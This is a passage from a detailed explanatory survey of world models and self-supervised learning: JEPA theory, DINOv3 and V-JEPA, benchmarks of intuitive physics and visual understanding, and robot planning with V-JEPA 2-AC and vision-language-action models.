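For a known z, the middle term averages to zero, because η is as often negative as positive, and η² averages to 1. The expected value of z′² − 1 is therefore ρ²(z² − 1), so the correlation is ρ². The same pattern holds for higher powers. We can build any feature from standard curves called Hermite polynomials, one for each degree d, and the curve of degree d has a correlation of ρ^d.

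If ρ is 0.9, a linear feature has a correlation of 0.9, a quadratic one 0.81 and a cubic one 0.729. A feature whose variance is half linear and half quadratic has a correlation of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.855. Its average squared change is 0.29, compared with 0.20 for the linear feature. Any nonlinear component increases this change, so a linear map minimizes it.

The features must also be uncorrelated, which prevents the network from learning the cup's position several times and ignoring its tilt. Together, these conditions ensure that the learned features differ from the true variables only by a rotation. One feature might mix position and tilt, but a linear probe can separate them. The paper verifies its proofs in Lean, except for some standard results it takes from the literature.

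The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The hidden variables must be independent, the statistics of the world must stay the same between the two views, and the noise must be additive. The representation also needs as many dimensions as there are hidden variables, and training has to find the best solution. Klindt and colleagues prove that, in worlds of this kind, only Gaussian variables guarantee a linear result. With other distributions, the slowest-changing feature of a variable still increases with the variable, but nonlinearly.

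They also prove that small departures from the ideal solution cause only small errors. The bound is weaker when consecutive views are very similar, as neighbouring frames of ordinary video often are, because linear and quadratic features then score almost the same. Their correlations differ by 0.09 at ρ = 0.9, but by only 0.0099 at ρ = 0.99.

In simulations that satisfied the assumptions, recovery was almost perfect with up to 2,048 hidden variables. A more realistic test used a simulated robot arm with two joints. The network received only images of the arm and had to recover the two joint angles. When the team drew the angles from the assumed Gaussian distribution, recovery reached an R² of 0.95.

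The next experiment used recordings of the arm reaching for goals under the control of a trained program. The representation no longer captured the joint angles faithfully, and the angles never explained more than half of its variation. With consecutive frames, a probe recovered one joint's angle moderately well (0.71) but could not recover the other's. The best spacing was eight frames, at which the probe recovered both angles fairly well (0.80 and 0.78), although the representation was still a distorted version of them.

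The recordings violated several assumptions. The arm spent most of its time in a few useful positions, and its joints moved at different speeds. Klindt and colleagues suggest collecting data through something closer to random exploration. This is hard to apply to learning from internet videos, most of which show people doing things on purpose, filmed by someone who chose where to point the camera.

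The theorem also covers only LeJEPA, which has no predictor. V-JEPA 2 has a predictor and no Gaussian term, so the theorem can't explain its results and isn't supported by them. In a small test, adding a predictor to LeJEPA barely changed recovery (from 0.989 to 0.988), but nobody has proved that this holds in general.

### Learning to see without labels

Large networks can learn useful representations of images without labels. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 7 billion parameters at Meta by matching views of unlabelled pictures. They then froze it and added smaller parts, trained with labels, for particular tasks. The system scored 66.1 out of 100 on COCO, a test of finding objects in photographs, and 63.0 on ADE20k, which involves assigning every pixel to a category. These results beat specialised systems whose developers had adjusted the whole network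 for the task.

Compared with CLIP's successors, which are trained on captions, DINOv3 was about as good at judging a whole picture and much better at tasks that depend on each part of it, such as estimating depth. This makes sense because a caption describes a scene as a whole and rarely mentions where each edge lies. The same training method also worked on satellite images, which seldom come with captions.

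In networks above about 300 million parameters, the representations of individual patches got worse during long training runs, even as performance on whole images improved. Siméoni and colleagues fixed this with Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the network.

Video models had a similar weakness. V-JEPA 2 measured its loss only on missing patches, so nothing directly required the representations of visible patches to stay accurate. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) applied the loss to visible patches too, and at several layers of the encoder. Accuracy at recognising hand movements hardly changed, rising from 77.3% to 77.7%, but the new model estimates depth precisely with only a linear probe. Success at grasping objects with a real robot rose by 20 percentage points.

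These results support LeCun's claim that a network can learn to see without reproducing pixels. They are weaker evidence for JEPA, since DINOv3 relies mainly on matching views of the same image. Recognising objects and estimating depth are also far from the reasoning and planning that he expects of human-level AI. Good scores on these tests don't show whether a model understands physics.

### The case for predicting raw data

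The success of language models is the best argument for predicting raw data. The Decoder reports a debate in which Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, compared next-token prediction to evolution, in which a simple rule applied on a huge scale produces complicated results. He pointed out that language models solve Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and saw no sign that progress was levelling off. LeCun replied that the models have superhuman knowledge in text form but no real understanding of physical reality.

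Brown's position has become stronger since then, at least in mathematics. Reinforcement learning also contributed to those achievements, but it started from models that had learned to predict tokens. No JEPA has produced anything comparable. LeCun can fairly answer that text is the easy case, because people have already done the abstraction by choosing what to write down.

Predicting raw data also has practical advantages. The targets are fixed, which rules out the collapse that JEPA's designers have to prevent. Developers can compare losses between models and fit scaling laws to them. They can also inspect what a model generates for errors, whereas a JEPA needs a separate decoder or language model to turn its predictions into something people can see or read.

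Models that generate pictures and video are also still improving. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) presents a model pretrained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data. It can generate up to a minute of video from a few pictures and reconstruct a real scene in 3D from photographs. World Labs reports that the model improves with more computation and beats specialised models at 3D reconstruction. These results count against the view that predicting pixels is a dead end, though a model that predicts abstract representations might still learn the same things with less computation.

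The two approaches are also closer than the debate suggests. In their October 2026 paper, Balestriero and LeCun show that the loss for next-token prediction has the same two parts as a JEPA's:

−log p(y) = −⟨h, w_y⟩ + log Σᵥ e^⟨h, wᵥ⟩

Here h is the representation of the text so far, w_y is the representation of the token that came next, and the angle brackets measure how well two representations match. The first part rewards a good match with that token. The second part adds up the matches with every token in the vocabulary and penalises a high total, which prevents collapse. A network that gave every text the same h could predict only how common each token is.

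They argue that the important difference is what each method treats as a match. Next-token prediction matches the start of a document with its continuation, which has the same author and style. Their text JEPA matches different descriptions of the same picture, which share only the scene. The JEPA, with 109 million parameters, agreed more closely with a vision model than the 72-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5 did, scoring 0.184 to 0.154 on Huh and colleagues' nearest-neighbour test. The JEPA also needed 42 times fewer examples than next-token prediction to reach the same score on the same texts.

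This is an impressive gain in efficiency, but only at matching a vision model's judgments of which captions are similar. It doesn't show that the text JEPA can write, calculate or answer questions. The text JEPA also had an advantage over Qwen2.5, which learned mostly from ordinary text. Each picture in the JEPA's training data had one description from the web and two from an image-captioning system built on a language model, so it learned partly from the output of a model that had processed the pictures. The language model trained on the same texts had this advantage too.

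### What AMI Labs has shown

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) to build world models on the JEPA principle. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion. It had no product or research result of its own at the time, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. The closest it had to a research result was VL-JEPA, a vision-language model that LeCun and some of his future colleagues had published in December 2025. The 1.6-billion-parameter model reportedly matched the best 2-billion-parameter models at understanding images, with 2.85 times fewer decoding operations.

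AMI Labs' chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, has told people not to expect quick results. He says in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* that AMI "starts with fundamental research", unlike startups that release a product within three months. In September, the company's head of world models, Michael Rabbat, said it was still in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. AMI has explored uses in manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors.

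AMI's name now appears on some research, including the October paper on text JEPAs, which lists both LeCun and Balestriero as members of the company. It studies how representations align, and its main model is hundreds of times smaller than a large language model. V-JEPA 2 and DINOv3, which are much stronger evidence for learning without predicting pixels, came from Meta. AMI has not yet publicly demonstrated the "universal world model" it wants to build, so LeCun's central prediction, that such a model will reason and plan better than a language model, remains untested.

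## What do models trained on images and video understand, and what do they miss?

Models trained on images and video recognise objects and scenes very well, and some have learned simple physical regularities, such as that hidden objects still exist. They do much worse when a scene is realistic, when objects interact, or when the answer depends on something a picture implies but doesn't show. It is hard to measure how much physics they have learned, because a model can pass or fail the usual tests for reasons unrelated to physics.

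### Measuring surprise

Because babies can't answer questions, psychologists test whether they expect a hidden ball to still exist by showing them two nearly identical scenes. In one, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out the other side, and in the other it never reappears. If babies look longer at the impossible scene, psychologists take this as a sign that it surprised them by violating an expectation.

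Researchers have adapted this violation-of-expectation test for video models by replacing looking time with prediction error. The model processes the first frames of a clip and predicts the representations of the frames that follow. A program then measures the average absolute difference between the predictions and the representations of what the clip really shows, much as V-JEPA 2's training loss does. Researchers call this error, E, surprise, though nothing about it implies a feeling. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, write the score for a matched pair of clips as:

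S = E_impossible − E_possible

The model passes the test for a pair of clips if S is positive. For example, a cup slides behind a box, and the model predicts (0.5, 0.2) for the moment when the cup should reappear. If the possible clip gives (0.4, 0.3), the error is 0.1. If the cup has vanished in the impossible clip, which gives (0.1, 0.6), the error is 0.4, so S, the difference between the two errors, is 0.3. A model that guessed would pass on half of the pairs.

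*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, an opinion paper from 2025, says the measure assumes that a model whose predictions capture real physics should have lower surprise for possible videos than for impossible ones. Lower surprise could have other causes, so it doesn't by itself show that a model's predictions capture real physics.

### V-JEPA and the simple tests

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of this test on V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, which was not trained on the test clips. On IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, V-JEPA identified the impossible clip 98% of the time. It scored 66% on a second benchmark, GRASP, and 62% on a third, InfLevel-lab.

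VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. So did two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Because the language models can't produce a prediction error for video, the team tested them differently, by showing them both clips and asking which was impossible. A model that had learned the relevant physics could still fail this test if it was bad at comparing or describing clips.

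V-JEPA's accuracy varies widely between kinds of event. Smaller versions of the model scored 98% on whether an unsupported object should fall, compared with 58% for untrained networks. On hidden objects in the same benchmark, they scored 71%, compared with 54% for untrained networks. They did no better than untrained networks on collisions, or on whether one solid object can pass through another. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions are rare in the training videos, or that the model processes too few frames per second to follow them. The model also handles only three or four seconds of video at a time.

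The model needed surprisingly little variety in its training video. Trained on 128 hours of unique video, which the paper rounds up to a week, it still scored above 70% on every property the team considered. But training repeated this video about 2,000 times, the equivalent of 30 years of viewing.

The kind of video mattered more than the amount. A model trained on tutorials, such as cooking videos, did best, while one trained only on short clips of people handling objects scored near chance. This is surprising if handling objects is the best way to learn about them, but the tutorial collection was also much larger, which may explain some of the difference.

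Garrido and colleagues take these results as evidence against the idea that a system needs built-in knowledge of objects to develop physical intuitions. The evidence is good for hidden objects in simple scenes. They also conclude that predicting in a learned representation space is the key ingredient, but support for that conclusion has since weakened.

### IntPhys 2

Four months later, a team that included several of the same researchers published a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). The team used a game engine to make 1,416 realistic videos with shadows, complex backgrounds and a camera that sometimes moves. Something hides part of the action in every scene, often for longer than in earlier tests.

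Each scene has four videos, arranged so that the same movement is possible in one pair and impossible in the other. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path. It must bounce back if a brick blocks the path and roll straight on otherwise. A model that found one kind of movement harder to predict, whether or not there was a brick, would get one pair right and the other wrong.

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
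|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos (4 billion parameters) | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | not given | 96.4% | 92.4% |

V-JEPA's score fell from almost perfect to almost chance. Scores on the main set are biased upward, because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. On the held-out set, which allowed only one run, V-JEPA 2 got 97 of 172 pairs right (56.4%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twenty.

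The first column also complicates the earlier conclusion about representations. Cosmos, a video model from Nvidia, predicts in the compressed space of an autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input. This method is much closer to predicting pixels than V-JEPA's is, yet Cosmos scored 85.4% on the simple scenes, so a model evidently doesn't have to be a JEPA to pass IntPhys.

The language models in the table are from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't describe systems such as GPT-6 Astra. Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026) report the highest later score, 93.3%, in *GEOPHYS*, but it should be interpreted with care. They passed each frame through four networks that had learned only from still images or were partly built from fixed filters modelled on the visual system. They then measured how smoothly the representation changed from frame to frame, on the theory that an impossible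 event makes the change less smooth. Individually, the four networks scored between 58.8% and 61.7%.

The 93.3% comes from combining the four networks, according to the paper by using the answer from whichever is most confident. But that is close to the 93.75% that four networks would score by guessing independently, with a 50% chance of being right each time, if a pair counted as solved whenever any of them was right. The paper's figures are also inconsistent, because one network averages 61.7% overall but scores no more than 52.9% at any of the three levels of difficulty. The individual scores are therefore a safer comparison, and they are only slightly better than V-JEPA 2's.

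Internò and colleagues don't claim that these networks represent physics. Their measure gives the same result when a video plays backwards, so it couldn't distinguish a cup breaking from a cup reassembling itself.

### Is it surprise about physics?

In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) separated physics from movement in an experiment with V-JEPA 2. They rendered a sphere that fell towards either a solid platform or an opening, then either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling.

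| Below the sphere | Possible event | Impossible event | Higher average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Stops | Falls through | Stops |
| Opening | Keeps falling | Stops in mid-air | Stops |

V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error when the sphere stopped than when it kept falling, whether it was above a platform or an opening. Testing only the opening would suggest that the model understands support, while testing only the platform would suggest that it expects the sphere to fall through a solid surface. Continuing to fall may be easier to predict than a sudden stop.

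The team also tried using one error threshold, chosen on separate scenes, to flag impossible clips. It was right 80.7% of the time over the opening and 27.1% on the platform, and it flagged about 69% of the possible clips as impossible. In other tests, with a smaller V-JEPA 2, changing the colours throughout a clip lowered the error. Repeating a single frame usually raised it, even though a frozen picture should be the easiest thing to predict. But the scoring method in those tests let information from the later frames reach the model, so the sphere experiment is better evidence.

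These findings don't account for V-JEPA's 98% on IntPhys. That benchmark also swaps which movements are possible and which are impossible, so a constant preference for one movement would have scored about 50%. The sphere experiment also depends on solidity, which Garrido and colleagues had already found to be a weak point. The result mostly undermines using surprise without such balanced pairs, for example to flag single videos or rank generated ones.

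Xu and Cai examined where in the picture the surprise occurs. Averaging over a whole frame can hide a small violation. If V-JEPA divides a frame into 196 patches and a vanished cup raises the error by 0.4 in five of them, the average rises by only 0.01. A drop of 0.02 in the other patches, perhaps from a moving shadow, would outweigh that rise.

Researchers marked the patches and frames that show each violation, then compared the score there with the score for everything after the violation began. One small model was right on 47 of 150 pairs by both measures and wrong on 60 by both. The measures disagreed on the other 43 pairs (28.7%), with the model right on 24 only by the local score and on 19 only by the overall score. In those 19 pairs, the model was counted as detecting an impossible event even though its error at the event was lower in the impossible video than in the possible one.

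This model was trained only briefly, on video from infants' head cameras, and was right less than half the time by either measure. With longer training, the two measures agreed on about 89% of pairs, though accuracy stayed near 50%. The larger models did better. When only the marked patches counted, the original V-JEPA rose from about 68% to 73% on whether objects move continuously, while another small model fell from about 80% to 54%. So some of the large model's surprise does occur in the right place.

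Researchers can also train a probe on a model's representations to tell possible clips from impossible ones, without using prediction error. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) did this for every layer of V-JEPA 2 on the original IntPhys. Accuracy jumped from near chance to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network, peaked in the middle third and then declined. On IntPhys 2, Hristov and colleagues' probe of V-JEPA 2 reached only 57.9%, compared with 49.2% for a network trained to reconstruct pixels. In 97.7% of cases, the same V-JEPA 2 representations were enough to identify which colour or brightness change had been applied to a clip. V-JEPA 2 has therefore learned something about physical events, but a simple probe can extract very little of it in realistic scenes.

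### What video generators get right and wrong

A video generator draws what happens next, so people can inspect its mistakes directly. The most optimistic claims are about Google's Veo 3. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) tested it by giving it a picture and an instruction, which it turned into an eight-second clip. The paper argues from these clips that Veo 3 can do many visual tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, such as outlining objects or solving mazes, and compares this with language, where one model trained on prediction replaced many specialised ones.

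It is not always clear whether Veo or the language model that rewrites its instructions solved a task. The paper acknowledges that the language model probably solved some of them, and it treats the two as a single system. That is fair for judging a product, but it makes the results weaker evidence about what models learn from video prediction.

A model can answer physics questions correctly in text and still get the physics wrong in video. *One Model, Two Physical Stories* (2026) tested a series of models that produce both. The models correctly answered all 22 text questions about four physical mechanisms, but their videos of the same situations often broke the same rules. Including the correct outcome in the prompt changed the videos but didn't reliably fix them. The study covers only one series of models, but it is direct evidence that a unified model's abilities in one modality can fail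 to carry over to another.

*WorldBench* (2026) tests one physical concept at a time by having a model continue a short clip. It scores how much the objects in the continuation overlap with their correct positions, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). One version of Cosmos scored 0.70 on scenes with columns but 0.21 on scenes with two balls. An older version scored 0.37 on a bouncing ball over 33 frames and 0.16 over 121. The measure is strict, since a ball that bounces realistically but lands one ball's width away gets no credit. Even so, an error that grows over a few seconds matters a great deal if the model is used for planning.

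A generator can also be tested on videos it didn't make, by checking whether it assigns a higher probability to the possible clip in a pair than to the impossible one. Internò and colleagues report results for 12 generators on LikePhys, a benchmark of this kind. The averages ranged from 39% to 56%, roughly what guessing would produce, but guessing doesn't explain the results for every scene. For waving flags, eight of the 12 generators preferred the impossible clip about four times in five. As with the falling sphere, they were probably responding to some other difference between the clips.

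The same paper shows that generators can do better than their typical output. MAGI-1 received three seconds of real video and generated the next five. It scored 50.0 on a scale where 100 means matching the real event as closely as a second take of it would. Generating 16 versions and keeping the one with the smoothest path through the image networks raised the score to 64.5, and always keeping the highest-scoring version would have raised it to 72.9. The model's outputs therefore often included better continuations, much as a base language model often produces a correct answer only after many attempts.

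### Ordinary seeing

Questions about still pictures avoid many of these complications, and the best models now usually answer the easy ones correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 elementary questions, some in text and some with pictures. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

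The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in families of four close variants. When a model had to answer all four correctly on repeated tries, the average for the same five models fell to 85.8%. If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right 89% of the time, and 16 in a row 61% of the time. Since the test requires more than four correct answers per family, the models' errors must be concentrated in particular questions.

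Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. These figures come from a test that overrepresents whatever models found hard in May or June 2026, because each family of questions started from one that at least one of five models got wrong in four tries at that time. According to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, models have improved significantly on the test in the past six months.

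A second benchmark from November, *HumanSightBench* (2026), has 2,876 short questions that people find easy, on tasks from reading text to following a moving object. Current models show consistent weaknesses on it too.

Models fall much further behind people when the answer isn't directly visible. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) tested people and 25 models on 522 pictures and videos, with questions such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or why someone stopped running after a bus. People answered 93.1% correctly. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol at 46.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 44.6%. Most models did worse on video than on pictures, and worst on social situations.

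The human score is high partly by design, because reviewers kept only 15% of the draft questions and dropped any whose answer they didn't all agree on. Models also had to meet all of a question's marking criteria, as judged by another AI model. Neither factor explains a gap of almost 40 points, since people answered under the same free-form conditions. People were right 85.7% of the time even when they said they were unsure.

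### Why do models miss things?

Guo and colleagues classified 8,573 wrong answers. They attributed 53% to misperceiving something visible, such as an object's size or the way a person is facing, and 41% to failing to infer something the picture doesn't show. They attributed only 5% to faulty logic applied to the right facts. Weak reasoning is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the errors, but at least three other causes are possible.

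The vision encoder may be one cause of models' errors on visual questions. Tong and colleagues found that SigLIP 2's later layers lose much of an image's detail. If the encoder has discarded the steam above a mug, the model cannot recover it by reasoning, which would explain why extra reasoning helps so little with visual questions. However, some errors might instead occur because the model cannot put into words the detail that the encoder has kept.

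The V-JEPA 2 probes suggest another possibility, that information is present in a network's middle layers but fades before the output. The encoder would then have learned enough, but the system would be taking its representations from the wrong layer. Nobody has shown that this happens in the leading chatbots.

In Guo and colleagues' test, tools that let a model manipulate the image narrowed the gap but didn't close it. We can't learn much about lost detail from this result, because the team had already removed questions that a sharper close-up would answer.

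Another possible explanation is reliance on language. As the experiments on vision laziness suggested, a model may answer from what is usually true and make too little use of the picture. Guo and colleagues checked whether their test could be answered from the text alone by removing the pictures and videos, and GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 53.6% to 6.6%. Most of the questions it still got right had two possible answers, and it picked one and invented supporting details.

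So the model depends on the pictures for nearly all of its correct answers. The test doesn't show how often the model's expectations override what is in a picture. Measuring that would require pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite answers. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) describes MVP, a benchmark that uses similar pairs of videos and gives a model credit only if it answers correctly for both.

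The training data are the third possible cause, and they fit the pattern of errors best. When five or more models failed the same question in Guo and colleagues' test, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason, although they came from different companies. This suggests a shared cause, and most such models are trained on captions from the web. Captions seldom mention which way someone is facing or whether a gap is wide enough for a car. Errors about direction caused 42% of the failures on questions about what would happen next, and errors about size and fit caused 62% of the failures on questions about what an object or space could be used for. However, the companies may also use similar encoders, and the study didn't separate the effects of the encoders from those of the training data.

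A simpler limit for video is that models receive only a small part of it. *PhysMRV* (2026), which tests newer vision-language models on IntPhys 2, gives them one frame per second. At that rate, a ball could pass through a brick between two frames without either frame showing it.

None of these limits looks fixed, at least for pictures. On Guo and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 23.5%, Opus 5 30.5% and Opus 5.5 44.6%. OpenAI's Sol models improved less evenly, with GPT-5.6 scoring 30.0%, GPT-6 31.2% and GPT-6.1 46.6%.

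## Can what is learned by watching be used to act?

What a model learns by watching video can help a robot act, at least in simple tasks. One model learned mostly from internet video, then needed only about 62 hours of robot recordings to pick up and move objects in two unfamiliar labs. The best commercial systems do more, including useful factory work, but their published successes are in predefined tasks and fall well short of general competence in a home.

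A pretrained model can be used to control a robot in two main ways. In planning with a world model, a program uses the model to predict the results of many possible movements, and the robot makes the one with the best predicted result. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs the robot's movements directly, without this search. It has usually been trained on recordings of people operating robots.

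### How V-JEPA 2-AC plans

Internet video shows what happens, but it doesn't record the commands that would make a robot do the same. V-JEPA 2 learned by predicting the representations of missing patches, so on its own it can't predict what will happen if a robot arm moves ten centimetres to the left. Assran and colleagues added this ability in a second stage. They froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with about 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of recordings of one type of robot arm. They called the result V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

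The recordings come from Droid, a public collection in which people controlled the arm remotely. Each frame has seven numbers, three for the position of the robot's hand, three for its orientation and one for its grip. The change in these numbers from one frame to the next counts as the action. The predictor receives the frames and actions so far and predicts the representation of the next frame. The training used no labels for the task or for success. Failed attempts were also useful, because they show what a movement does.

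To set a task, a person provides a goal image, such as a photograph of a cup in its new place. The system then works in a loop:

1. The encoder turns the current camera picture and the goal image into representations.
2. A planning program draws 800 random movements of at most about 13 centimetres each.
3. The predictor estimates the representation that would follow each movement.
4. The program finds the movements whose predicted results are closest to the goal and draws new ones similar to them. It refines the selection ten times.
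5. The robot makes the resulting movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the loop starts again.

The distance to the goal is:

E = ‖ P(a; s, z) − z_goal ‖₁

Here z is the representation of the current picture, s is the state of the robot's hand, a is a proposed movement and P is the predictor. Suppose the goal's representation is (0.6, 0.2). If the predictor gives (0.5, 0.2) for a movement to the right and (0.1, 0.4) for a movement up, the distances from the goal are 0.1 and 0.7, so the robot moves right.

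The predictions don't have to be exact. In one test the correct movement was about 10 centimetres, and the model gave its best score to a movement of about 5 centimetres in the right direction. An error like this matters little when the robot looks again and replans after every step.

### The results in two labs

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC on robot arms in two labs that did not appear in the Droid recordings, without collecting any data there. They compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action model that had trained on more than a million robot recordings before they fine-tuned it on all of Droid. V-JEPA 2-AC used only 23,000 recordings. In the second lab only, they also compared it with Nvidia's video generator Cosmos, which they fine-tuned on Droid and used for planning.

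| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Cosmos, second lab | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

V-JEPA 2-AC's advantage over Octo is good evidence that watching can replace a lot of robot practice, since Octo had far more practice. But the two systems differ in many other ways, and neither comparison tests V-JEPA 2-AC without its video pretraining, so the table can't show how much of the success came from that pretraining.

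Cosmos was trained on 20 million hours of video, about twenty times as much as V-JEPA 2, so the amount of video can't explain the difference between them. Speed explains part of it. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds and tried ten times as many candidates per round. A task of 18 steps would therefore take 72 minutes with Cosmos and about five with V-JEPA 2-AC. Cosmos might have done better if it had tried as many candidates, but at the same speed it would have needed about 40 minutes per movement.

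How realistic a model's video looks is also a poor guide to how useful its predictions are. The survey *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) reports that, among the leading video generators, visual realism doesn't correlate with how well they capture physics.

The success rates are imprecise because each lab ran only ten trials per task. With 20 trials per task in total, a measured rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate between about 58% and 92%. The arm also placed the box in 65% of trials but grasped it in only 25%, which is odd because it has to grip a box to place it. The two tests must have differed in difficulty, or chance played a large part.

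The robot also had help from people, who supplied two intermediate images for pick-and-place tasks as well as the final one. The intermediate images showed the object in the gripper and then near its destination, and the program switched from one image to the next after a fixed number of steps. The planner needed these images because it looked only one movement ahead. Reaching for a cup on the left doesn't make the scene look more like a picture of the cup on the right, so the planner wouldn't select that movement if it had only the final image. Looking further ahead is hard because prediction errors build up and the number of possible sequences of movements grows exponentially.

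The team also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. The model has to infer from the picture which way is left for the robot, often when the robot's base is out of view. Moving the camera could therefore break the system.

### What happens when the colours change?

Other world models have similar weaknesses. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. Two, LeWM and PLDM, are JEPAs that learn their representations from recordings of the task. The third, DINO-WM, plans with the frozen representations of DINOv2, an image network pretrained without labels.

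| Test situation | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from expert play, as in training | 94% | 78% | 92% |
| Taken from random play, normal colours | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Random play, block recoloured | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Random play, agent recoloured | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Random play, background recoloured | 6% | 6% | 10% |

LeWM's success rate at pushing a block fell from 94% to 51% when the test situations came from random play. Changing the background colour as well cut the success of both LeWM and PLDM from about half to 6%, even though colour doesn't affect the physics of the task. DINO-WM had already lost most of its ability in the random-play tests. Its pretrained image network made it less sensitive to colour, but didn't help much when the block and the agent were in unusual positions.

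Maes and colleagues also found that prediction error was a poor guide to whether a plan would work. The errors of successful and failed plans overlapped heavily, even in the most unusual conditions. This raises doubts about the whole approach, which trains models to reduce prediction error in the hope that better plans will follow. The models they tested were small and learned a single simulated task, so V-JEPA 2, with its much more varied training, could be more robust.

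### Learning to predict and act together

A planner that starts from random movements wastes most of its effort on useless ones. Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026), in *LeWAM*, published in October, trained a network of about 17 million parameters to predict what will happen and to propose what to do. Its loss has three parts:

L = L_dyn + L_act + λ L_sig

L_dyn is the error in predicting the next representation, and L_act is the error in recovering recorded actions from noise, using the same flow matching that generates pictures. L_sig is SIGReg, the term that prevents collapse in LeJEPA, and λ is its weight. L_dyn and L_act both train the same encoder. This should help the encoder keep what matters for control, because a model trained only to predict can concentrate on the unchanging parts of a scene, which are easy to predict.

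LeWAM's planner starts with candidate plans proposed by the network itself, then adjusts each one step by step to bring the predicted result closer to the goal. In simulation, this raised the success rate from 28.6% with LeWM to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of contact between objects. When the goal was 100 steps away, the success rate rose from 10.9% to 46.2%. The planner was also 32 times faster.

Results from a different model from Nvidia, also called LeWAM, suggest another reason to start from learned proposals. In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026) report that a planner free to try any movement can exploit the world model's mistakes by finding movements that work only in the prediction. They got better results by searching through the noise from which the network generates its actions.

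Fu and colleagues showed gains from their planner only in simulation. On real robots, they used the network's proposals without planning, and the network succeeded in 33.3% of 90 trials. The success rate was 38.9% for Diffusion Policy, an established imitation method, and 28.9% for π0.5, a much larger model from the company Physical Intelligence. With so few trials, these differences could easily be due to chance.

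### From Gato to Gemini Robotics 2.5

Vision-language-action models come from the idea that movements can be represented as tokens, as text and images are. In 2022 DeepMind's Gato used one set of weights to play video games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm, but learning one task gave only limited help with the others.

The next step was to start from a model already trained on web data. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, compares Google's RT-2, announced in July 2023, to GPT-3. Google took a language model that could also process images and trained it to generate robot actions. The hope was that a robot told to pick up a mug could already recognize one from the web training, and would need robot recordings only to learn how to grip it. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes the same approach, with robot-action data added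 to the training of Gemini 2.0.

Google now divides the work of controlling a robot between two models. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu) describes a model that talks to people, plans the steps of a task and passes each one to a vision-language-action model that moves the robot. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in July that a smaller version of the vision-language-action model could adapt to a completely new robot with a few hours of data.

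Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports tests on more than 200 tasks, from serving food with tongs to using a pipette, with success rates 30% to 100% higher than the previous version's. These are relative gains, so they don't show how often the robots succeed. A 100% gain could be a rise from 20% to 40% or from 50% to 100%.

Physical Intelligence's π0.7, from April 2026, combines a 4-billion-parameter language model with a smaller network that generates movements. It also uses part of the planning approach. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, a second, lightweight world model draws pictures of what each intermediate step should look like. People had to supply such pictures for V-JEPA 2-AC.

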